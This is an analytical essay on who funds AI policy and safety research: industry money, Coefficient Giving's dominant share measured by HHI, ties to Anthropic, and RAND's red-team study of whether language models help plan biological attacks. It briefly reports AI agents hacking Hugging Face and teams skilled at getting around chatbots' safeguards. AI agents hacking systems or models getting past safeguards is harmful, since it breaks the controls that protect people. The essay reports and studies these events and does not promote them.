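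Casper and his co-authors see a parallel with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research as a way to delay regulation. The parallel shows that calls for more research can serve an industry, but not that this one was wrong. Twelve of the article's authors had no such undisclosed ties, and it is reasonable to want good evidence before passing a costly law. The omission still matters because a legislator would probably have read the article differently if the five positions had been printed beside the names.

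The deeper problem is access to evidence. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies differ from most earlier industries because they control the data as well as much of the research funding. When conservative think tanks denied that the planet was warming, scientists could answer them with temperature records that the oil companies did not own. But outside researchers studying how a social media feed affects teenagers need records that only the company has.

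Bak-Coleman and colleagues take their examples mainly from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta worked with academics on a series of studies of the 2020 American election, approved every experimental design and chose academic leaders who already had ties to the company. The researchers published their plans in advance, a standard safeguard against hiding unwelcome results. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution.

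They also found that researchers had used different standards for good and bad effects. One of the election studies found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. If leaving had no effect, a result that strong would appear by chance about 1.5% of the time, which normally counts as significant. Because the researchers were testing many outcomes at once, they applied a correction that raised the figure to 7.6%, which was no longer significant. Such corrections are good practice, but in an earlier Meta study of users' well-being, researchers had accepted anything below 10% when reporting benefits. Each choice is defensible alone, so a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the studies.

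Some of the evidence is weaker. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people it has funded, while a search found only 472 independent academic papers acknowledging Meta's money. This gap doesn't show how many researchers hid their funding, because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, and some grants never lead to a paper. Most of the cases also concern social media, but the argument probably applies at least as strongly to AI, since AI companies hold the records of how people use their models and have some models that outsiders cannot test at all.

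*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) examines the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors do not always name their funders. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none.

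Companies may simply choose the strongest researchers, or supply computing power that makes striking results possible, so the citations do not show that company money buys attention. The researchers also found that industry-funded papers cited one another more than they cited other work, but the difference was only about 2%. Nearly all of this research is technical. For work closer to policy, the researchers cite an earlier study, which found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. A financial tie can be as slight as an old grant, but a government looking for experts with no connection to the industry would have to exclude most of those papers.

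### Reasons to take the money

Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose cutting universities off from industry, because collaboration can give researchers data they could not otherwise get and help turn their findings into products. Likewise, a think tank writing about AI and jobs will do better work if it can use the latest models and talk to the people who build them. Companies can offer both, so refusing their help can also make a think tank's work less accurate.

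A ban on company money would also be hard to define. Bruckner, who worked with Transparify, a group that rates think tanks' openness about funding, asks how a gift from the King of Morocco differs from one from the Moroccan embassy, the state-owned phosphate company or that company's foundation. AI raises the same problem, because some of the philanthropic money for safety research comes from people who own shares in AI companies. Bruckner also notes that New America had always named its major donors, which spared it a far worse headline about secret funding.

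The remaining argument for company money is that it adds variety to a field with few large donors. As with nuclear deterrence, the strength of this argument depends on whether the donors disagree. They do disagree on regulation, where Anthropic and OpenAI's president have backed opposing campaigns. But they all have a commercial reason to say that companies should be building more powerful AI, so their money brings no such balance to that question. An institute that takes company money for work on jobs or benefits would be wise to pay for its work on that question from another source.

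## The dominance of one funder in AI safety

An institute that wants to study AI without taking money from AI companies usually turns to philanthropy. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, most philanthropic money comes through one organisation, Coefficient Giving. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

### One couple's fortune

Coefficient Giving looks for projects, investigates them and advises donors on which to support. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff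 of its own. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

AI is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, along with global health and farm animal welfare. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists were considering it. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. The head of this work thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only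 one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation.

Most of this money goes to research and training, but Coefficient also supports many of the groups that advise governments on AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Coefficient gave $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, before it launched in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. Almost all of CSET's funding came from Coefficient. Coefficient has also funded AI work at RAND and CNAS. Epoch AI, the institute behind the FrontierMath benchmark, has a new $68 million grant over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years.

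### How concentrated the funding is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. If one funder supplied all the money, the HHI would be 10,000. The best available list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. The table uses the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026.

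| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share (%) | Share squared | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2 | 5,218 | 1,000 | 54.0 | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 13.5 | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6 | 112 | 200 | 10.8 | 117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3 | 28 | 100 | 5.4 | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | | | 100 | 5.4 | 29 |
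| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2 | 38 | 64 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 2.4 | 6 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6 | 7 | 40 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8 | 3 | 20 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1.3 | 1 | 33 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Total | 566 | | about 5,400 | 1,852 | | about 3,300 |

Coefficient's share alone accounts for nearly all of the HHI in both years. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, one of the rules American officials use to judge mergers, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Five equal funders would give an HHI of 2,000. The 2025 figure is equivalent to fewer than two equal funders, and the 2026 figure to about three.

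The estimates are rough. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which may not concern AI. Using the $351 million that Coefficient reported gives an HHI of about 5,000. But its public database omits some very large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Longview's expected $200 million for 2026 comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants.

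The table also counts some money twice, as when one funder gives to another, and leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety research. These omissions could matter for a university laboratory, which can apply for government grants, but they are unlikely to change the overall picture for philanthropy. The 2025 index would fall to 1,800 only if the table were missing about $415 million from many small donors, roughly as much as Coefficient gave.

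The figures understate the concentration in one respect, because some of the smaller funds also spend Moskovitz's money. He is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants and promised about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund with several donors. Adding these sums to Coefficient's raises the 2026 index to about 3,500.

### Depending on one donor

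Coefficient Giving agrees that its dominance of AI safety funding is a problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It also said that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source.

Grantees can't all get at least half of their budgets from funders other than Coefficient. The other funders in the table gave $157 million in 2025, so if every grantee had refused to let Coefficient supply more than half of its budget, Coefficient could have given away at most $157 million of its $409 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a group Coefficient thinks is doing well may still be short of money, either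 because it is looking for other donors, whose money is scarcer, or because Coefficient's staff haven't had time to consider a larger grant.

Such dependence may also affect what grantees are willing to do. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, writes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This sounds like the self-censorship that analysts of nuclear weapons described to Egeland and Pelopidas. But asking what a funder will think is a normal part of planning a budget, and Lewars doesn't say whether anyone dropped a project as a result. He also acknowledges that he runs an advisory business that would gain if donors spread their money around.

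The clearest harm from concentration is that one funder's mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient says it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more useful. It gave that research only $46 million in 2024, then $157 million in 2025. Coefficient said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a much smaller fund with its own donors, had supported some of the work in the meantime.

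Coefficient's influence over the agenda may grow even if its share of funding shrinks. Muehlhauser says his team is putting more effort into creating organisations by identifying a gap in the field, recruiting a founder and helping the new group start. This is sensible if nobody else is filling the gap, but it gives the funder much more control over the research questions than choosing among applications does. Berger warns in his letter against treating grantees almost like subcontractors. He wants staff to keep funding good proposals that don't fit their own strategy.

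Lewars proposes adding another funder as large as Coefficient. On the 2026 figures, this would lower the HHI to about 2,600, whereas doubling Coefficient's giving would raise it to about 5,100. With two such funders, an applicant rejected by one could go to the other.

He also gives the best arguments against his own proposal. New funders would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, might choose worse projects at first, and could pay for the same work twice. More independent funders also make it more likely that somebody will support a harmful project. If nine out of ten funders refuse to support a dangerous experiment, the tenth can still fund it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Lewars replies that a small number of funders can avoid it by comparing their assessments. He is probably right, but the more closely they coordinate, the less a rejected applicant gains from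 having several funders.

### Causes and groups left out

In June 2024, Berger announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation would stop supporting several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and no longer planned to expand into new causes in the near term. He apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise. The announcement did not list the areas, but a reader's comment on it named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally).

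The sums were small compared with Coefficient's total giving, but a field such as digital minds had few other funders. Good Ventures became willing to support work on digital minds again in 2025. The episode shows the limits of Coefficient's independence from its main donors. Its staff can recommend a grant, but if Good Ventures declines to pay for it, they have to find another donor.

Good Ventures may decline a grant for political reasons. Coefficient wrote in October 2025 that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but might not suit Good Ventures. By then Good Ventures had agreed to consider more right-of-centre proposals, case by case. Coefficient says it seeks other donors partly because a conservative group is more persuasive to conservatives when its money comes from the right. But if a funder's politics affect which AI policy groups can grow, legislators will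 hear a narrower range of arguments than the field could offer.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, closed in 2025 after failing to raise enough money. Its director, Green-Lowe, had appealed to the public for donations, saying the group would shut within 30 days because traditional donors would not pay for its work. He thought the group was doing important work and doing it well.

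Donors had told him that other projects seemed more valuable, but he did not know how they measured this. The centre had also made mistakes, including in hiring. Funders may reasonably have judged it a poor use of money, and foundations tend to be cautious about lobbying because of legal limits. The closure therefore does not prove that donors punished the group for its views. Still, a rejected group would normally try to persuade other funders, and that is much harder in a field where so much money depends on one organisation's judgement.

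### When a large funder leaves

Nuclear policy has already lost one of its largest donors. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that it spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, MacArthur announced in late 2020 that it was dropping nuclear weapons from its four main programmes. In 2021 it said it would leave the field altogether after a final $30 million of grants.

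The MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field because, as it explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, it saw no "line of sight" to its ambitious goals within the time it had set, not because the danger had passed. Other foundations had left for similar reasons. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, reports that the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations withdrew in the 1990s, when they saw few chances to change policy, and that the Hewlett Foundation later left for lack of measurable progress. After more than 40 interviews with people in the field, he found little reason to think that charities had directly reduced the risk of nuclear war, though they had brought new people and ideas into the debate.

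Success in this field means that something does not happen, which is hard to credit to a particular grant. Donors who insist on measurable progress are therefore likely to lose patience, however useful the work is. AI safety has the same problem. Coefficient is more tolerant of it because it entered AI safety on the argument that even a small chance of catastrophe justified the money. But if one couple changed their minds, AI safety could still lose more than half of its philanthropic funding.

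Other funders seem to have replaced part of the money after MacArthur's exit, which is somewhat reassuring. MacArthur gave about $17 million a year between 2015 and 2020, and Toma (2022) estimated that the field would be short of about $5 million a year after 2023, counting new funders. MacArthur also gave its grantees about three years to prepare. AI safety would be harder to rescue, because others would have to replace $1 billion a year rather than $17 million.

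One of the new nuclear funders was Longview Philanthropy, which was also the second-largest AI safety funder in 2025. The new funding therefore made the nuclear field more dependent on donors who also support AI safety. The exit also gave a larger role to donors with a stake in the existing nuclear order, as Egeland and Pelopidas had feared. If Coefficient left AI safety, the most obvious replacements would be AI companies and people who got rich from them.

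### Fellows in Congress

The most prominent attack on Coefficient's influence came in October 2023, when Politico reported that the funder was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI and related subjects in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Coefficient had effectively created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Some were in the offices of the three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Another had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to obtain licences for advanced AI.

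Nonprofits can legally pay for such fellows, and other organisations also place scientists and engineers in Congress. Congress has few staff with technical knowledge, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, argued that this shortage made it more vulnerable to corporate lobbyists. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests.

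The critics' larger complaint was about priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the catastrophic risks speculative science fiction.

Zwetsloot and Coefficient replied that Horizon neither screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risk nor told them which offices to join. However, in a document last updated in August 2022, Coefficient had said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not require a particular worldview. Horizon could have attracted mostly like-minded applicants without rejecting anyone for disagreeing. The office of Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators working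 with Schumer, said that senior aides always supervised its fellow, and the House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under policy staff. Politico showed that Coefficient's money had brought people into influential jobs, but not that those people had changed any bill.

The accusation that the fellows served AI companies is weaker. Raji argued that licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Coefficient, said that rules limited to the most powerful models would burden the largest companies and spare start-ups. Both effects are possible, because a small company would benefit from the rule until it tried to build a model powerful enough to need a licence, and the rule could then keep it out. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which does not fit the idea that the network was simply promoting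 Anthropic's policies.

Later events have also supported Coefficient's priorities more than its critics expected. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said the early bets now looked "quite prescient". Berger has an interest in defending those bets, and a hack is far from human extinction, but the incident makes loss of control over AI look much less like science fiction. It doesn't address Raji's worry that Congress would neglect other harms.

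### Ties to Anthropic

Coefficient has close links to Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board when Politico published its report. Levine said he had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment into philanthropy.

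The accusations became sharper in 2026. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. She said that Coefficient refused to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient and disclosed this in the article. In September, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, in which Crozier (2026) made a similar charge about the backers of groups that warn of AI's harms.

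When Berger was asked whether Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", he replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said that it did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Then, in October 2026, Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate any shares they received by investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. This is meant to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy from depending on how well the companies do.

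This is a better safeguard than Moskovitz's 2023 promise. If he makes a profit on Anthropic and spends it on AI safety, he gains nothing personally, but the causes he cares about do better when Anthropic does. Giving the shares to an unrelated charity removes that connection. The new policy covers the companies that Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in, so the safeguard's value also depends on what happens to shares Moskovitz bought earlier.

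Shared beliefs are harder to deal with. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers cases where staff, their relatives or others close to them could gain from a decision, but no such policy can change the fact that many people at Coefficient and Anthropic have the same friends and similar ideas about AI. Someone who thinks a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer might sincerely think a campaign to halt AI is a bad use of money. That person would send Elmore the same rejection letter as someone who wanted to protect Anthropic's profits.

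One rejected applicant's belief about a funder's motives can't settle the question, but outsiders could test the accusation with the same before-and-after comparison that would help to settle the case of the climate think tanks. If Coefficient's grantees became gentler towards Anthropic, but not towards OpenAI, after their first grants, that would support Elmore.

### New donors with AI shares

New money is on its way. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is already making grants. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees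 together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion. The estimate depends on both companies listing their shares and keeping their value, and nobody can force the donors to honour their pledges.

Only part of this money would go to AI safety, but even a small share could end Coefficient's dominance and lower the HHI further. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the expected index for 2026 would already be about 4,200 instead of 3,300. The foundation reduces measured concentration more than any other newcomer, even though an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's AI safety work and its wealth depends on OpenAI.

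An HHI counts each funder separately, which is misleading if their wealth rises and falls together. Suppose ten foundations each hold $500 million of shares in one AI company and give away 10% a year. Together they give $500 million in equal parts, so the HHI is 1,000, well below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. If the shares lose half their value and the foundations still give away 10%, the total falls to $250 million. All ten would also lose money from a law that hurt the company, so a researcher who proposed such a law might get the same response from each.

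TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when scrutiny was most needed. That would be true if the shares fell because of an accident or a scandal. If they fell because AI turned out less powerful than investors expected, there would be less to scrutinise. The budget would also grow when the companies were growing fastest, which is when outside researchers might need it most.

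The second problem is more serious for AI risk analysis. Donors who own AI shares may sincerely want AI to be safe, and many of them joined Anthropic for that reason. But they are likely to prefer work that lets companies continue building powerful AI more safely over work on whether they should build it. Transformer expects Anthropic employees to give generously to groups that test models or study alignment, and to give little to groups such as PauseAI.

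Some groups refuse such money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives. The Astralis Foundation, which raises money from more than a dozen donors and expects to give about $100 million in 2026, turns down money from major AI companies and their employees. These rules don't cover every indirect link, since an investor who works elsewhere may own shares in the same companies, but they make it harder for a company's success to determine who studies it. Strict rules are easier to keep when Coefficient provides the funding. If AI wealth became the main source of funding, groups that refused it would be smaller than those that accepted it.

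### Several judges for one donor

Grantmaking can draw on more opinions without adding donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also invested in Anthropic, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The fund distributes his money through the S-process, in which several part-time recommenders judge the applicants separately.

In the S-process, each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation at different levels of funding, since an organisation's first $100,000 is usually more useful than its tenth. Software uses these estimates to calculate how each recommender would spend a share of the budget, and adds up the results. The donor then reviews them and decides what to pay. Suppose three recommenders each have $1 million to allocate, and only one of them likes a proposal to verify limits on AI chips. A majority vote would reject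 the proposal, but under the S-process it could still receive up to $1 million.

This protects unusual ideas from a majority who dislike them, so the process partly counters perspective filtering. But a single enthusiast can also get a harmful project funded, which is the weakness Lewars describes. Tallinn keeps the final decision, which limits both that risk and the recommenders' independence.

The 2026 round had both features. Twelve recommenders worked on three separate tracks, and Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor. The organisers had expected the Freedom track to receive $2 million to $4 million, but it received $31.2 million, almost half of the $63.1 million total. The recommenders were therefore probably not just carrying out a plan, although Moskovitz's arrival had also increased the budget.

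However, Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that organises the process, said that it had created "confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from some of the evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward. In response, the organisers set up a panel of outside organisations to advise on disputed grants, without the power to approve or veto them. In October the fund withdrew one recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements, and the donors refused to pay the rest of the grant. Donors may reasonably choose whom they support, but applicants to the next round now have a reason to be careful about what they say.

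Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, uses a similar method with at least fifteen evaluators and several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. The evaluators include some of AI safety's best-known writers, so the fund will probably draw on more opinions than a single grantmaker could offer, but mainly those of people who already think AI is dangerous.

Temporary judges may not choose worse projects than Coefficient's full-time staff. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article who has worked as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why Coefficient needed so many skilled grantmakers if part-timers could distribute millions after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that Coefficient could do the same if the part-timers chose well, and that the fund should stop if they didn't. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient was happy to support many of the same groups,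 but knew things about some of the others that made him doubtful. He also said that finding founders and starting new organisations took far more time than choosing among applications.

A researcher could check his first answer, because both funders publish most of their grants. The researcher could look at the groups that recommenders supported and Coefficient declined, and see what they had produced a few years later. Private information about rejected applicants would still be missing, but Coefficient could share it with the fund's recommenders, as another reader of the article suggested, without publishing it.

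## RAND's studies of AI and biological weapons

Coefficient Giving funds work on AI and on biosecurity, and a concern in both fields is that a chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon. RAND took $16 million from Coefficient in 2023 and published an experiment on that question soon afterwards. The experiment found no danger, which is not what we would expect if think tanks' findings followed their donors' worries. A later RAND paper by other authors did find a danger.

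### Gifts to RAND's president

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, gave RAND $5.5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he saw fit. He spent it on a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. In October Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million on the same terms. Some of it went to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million more for the training programme and the research fund.

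These gifts were closer to core funding than to project funding, because Coefficient did not set a research question, though it did choose Matheny as the person who would. Coefficient said it was impressed by his earlier work, including his time at the White House and at CSET, its grantee at Georgetown University. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes Matheny's ties to CSET while he was in government, but concedes that these ties do not mean CSET's donors were dictating his opinions. The $16 million that RAND received in 2023 equals about 3% of its income in the year to September 2025.

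In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. Senator Ted Cruz described the report in a hostile letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Politico found that a senior RAND information scientist and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which required companies to report to the government on how they trained and tested their most powerful models.

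Days before the signing, Matheny had said openly that RAND was assisting the White House. After Politico asked about the work, a RAND spokesperson described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND exists to research critical topics and then share its findings. RAND did not deny helping in either reply, so the dispute is about how much it wrote.

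Cruz noted that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's technology and security centre, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. This is decent evidence that RAND's advice mattered, though the White House may have heard the same advice from others. The testimony shows that RAND had taken its position in public before the October gift, but not before the April one.

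The letter is unreliable in places. Cruz calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, but it mostly gives away Moskovitz and Tuna's money. He was more accurate about Matheny's other roles. Matheny had been one of the five trustees who oversee Anthropic, and he sat on the board of Horizon, which has placed some of its fellows at RAND.

### An experiment with fifteen teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of an enemy. The exercise tested whether a language model (the technology behind chatbots) would help terrorists plan a biological attack more than the internet alone would.

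The main experiment had 12 teams of three people, with three teams for each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and the other two could also use a language model, a different one for each team. RAND assigned the teams at random and did not name the models. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

Eight experts then marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging the biology and four the operation. They marked the plans alone, discussed them at a two-day meeting and marked them again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two average marks for each plan and took the square root, so a plan needed good marks in both to score well. For example, a plan with marks of 5 and 1 scored 2.2, while one with two 3s scored 3.

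| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the average of the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. No plan scored in the range the graders considered satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

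### What twelve teams can show

The scores in the table are consistent with the models having made plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. So they are fairly good evidence against a large benefit for teams like these, but poor evidence against a modest one. The results are only about three times as likely if the models made no difference as they are if the models raised scores by half a point. They are also poor evidence that chatbots hold attackers back.

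Mouton and colleagues said their sample could detect a difference of about one point, but a true difference of that size would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. They estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points, whereas a standard calculation from their scores gives about 16 times as many.

The problem was that the teams differed widely, and who was on a team evidently mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams with access to a model to the main twelve. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the worst results. The third consisted of experts in getting around chatbots' safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all. But its members seem to have succeeded by reading published research carefully, and their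 plan was scored without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' marks by more than half a point on average.

The experiment also did not separate the information the models contained from what their safeguards let them provide. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. RAND did not test models without safeguards, the case that matters most for deciding whether companies should release models that users can modify. The teams also wrote plans without carrying them out, which would be harder, as Mouton and colleagues pointed out. A model might help more or less with that than with planning.

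Mouton and colleagues were open about most of these limits, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful in its publicity. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might overstate the findings of a study that had looked only at planning. RAND also made the experiment the subject of its policy newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). So where RAND exaggerated, it made the risk sound smaller, the opposite of what one would expect from an institute trying to please a worried donor.

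### A blogger follows the footnotes

A few months before RAND published its result, the blogger 1a3orn accused other groups with the same donor of producing evidence that could only support one conclusion. 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* (2023) checks every source on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). That paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release in a form that anyone can download and modify.

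1a3orn asked whether the evidence shows that language models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information, rather than a lack of equipment or skill, stops people from making biological weapons. If either is false, a model adds little danger, however alarming its answers look.

Most of the sources did not address these questions. Some were explicitly speculative. Anthropic had said that models could help a bad actor more than the internet alone could, but it had not published the data. In the experiment that other policy papers cited most often, students without scientific training questioned chatbots, but no comparison group used a search engine. A second experiment, by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also lacked such a group.

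1a3orn then looked at who had funded the groups in the chain of citations. Coefficient had given SecureBio about $1.4 million, GovAI at least $5 million, and several others similar or smaller sums. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Coefficient might have sincerely wanted to know the answer and funded badly designed studies by accident, or it might have wanted "science" good enough for a footnote and got it. The truth could also lie somewhere between the two.

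The most useful reply came from one of the researchers behind the second SecureBio experiment. The team had discussed adding a search-engine group and decided against it, and the researcher agreed that the paper therefore did not show that current open models raised the risk from non-experts. But the researcher stood by the paper's main claim, which was about future models. The researcher argued that a good model is like a cheap expert tutor, and that anyone who expects such tutors to speed up medical research should expect them to help with weapons too.

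That argument is reasonable, but it did not need an experiment. If the case for concern depends on what later models will be able to do, showing that today's model can answer some questions adds very little, and policymakers may well overestimate its importance.

Other readers objected that GovAI's paper did not call for a ban on current models, and that a footnote said so. 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. But the paper had advised readers to assume that the next generation could be dangerous, so the distinction was less clear than the paper's defenders suggested.

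A researcher who had worked for another Coefficient grantee said that Coefficient had never asked the organisation to study anything specific, apart from one project. The same researcher pointed out that Coefficient had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Someone there wrote the paper that 1a3orn cited for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. This is the best answer to the charge that Coefficient was buying a conclusion, but it does not answer the milder charge that people who already feared AI were choosing the questions, running the experiments and citing one another.

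A SecureBio employee said that some researchers have seen evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, and that their public papers may look thin because they leave out the real reasons. This may be true, but secret evidence cannot be checked, as the employee conceded, and a researcher who has misread it will go on being wrong. 1a3orn replied that organisations which want laws based on secret evidence should be above reproach in everything they do publish, and should pay critics to work with them.

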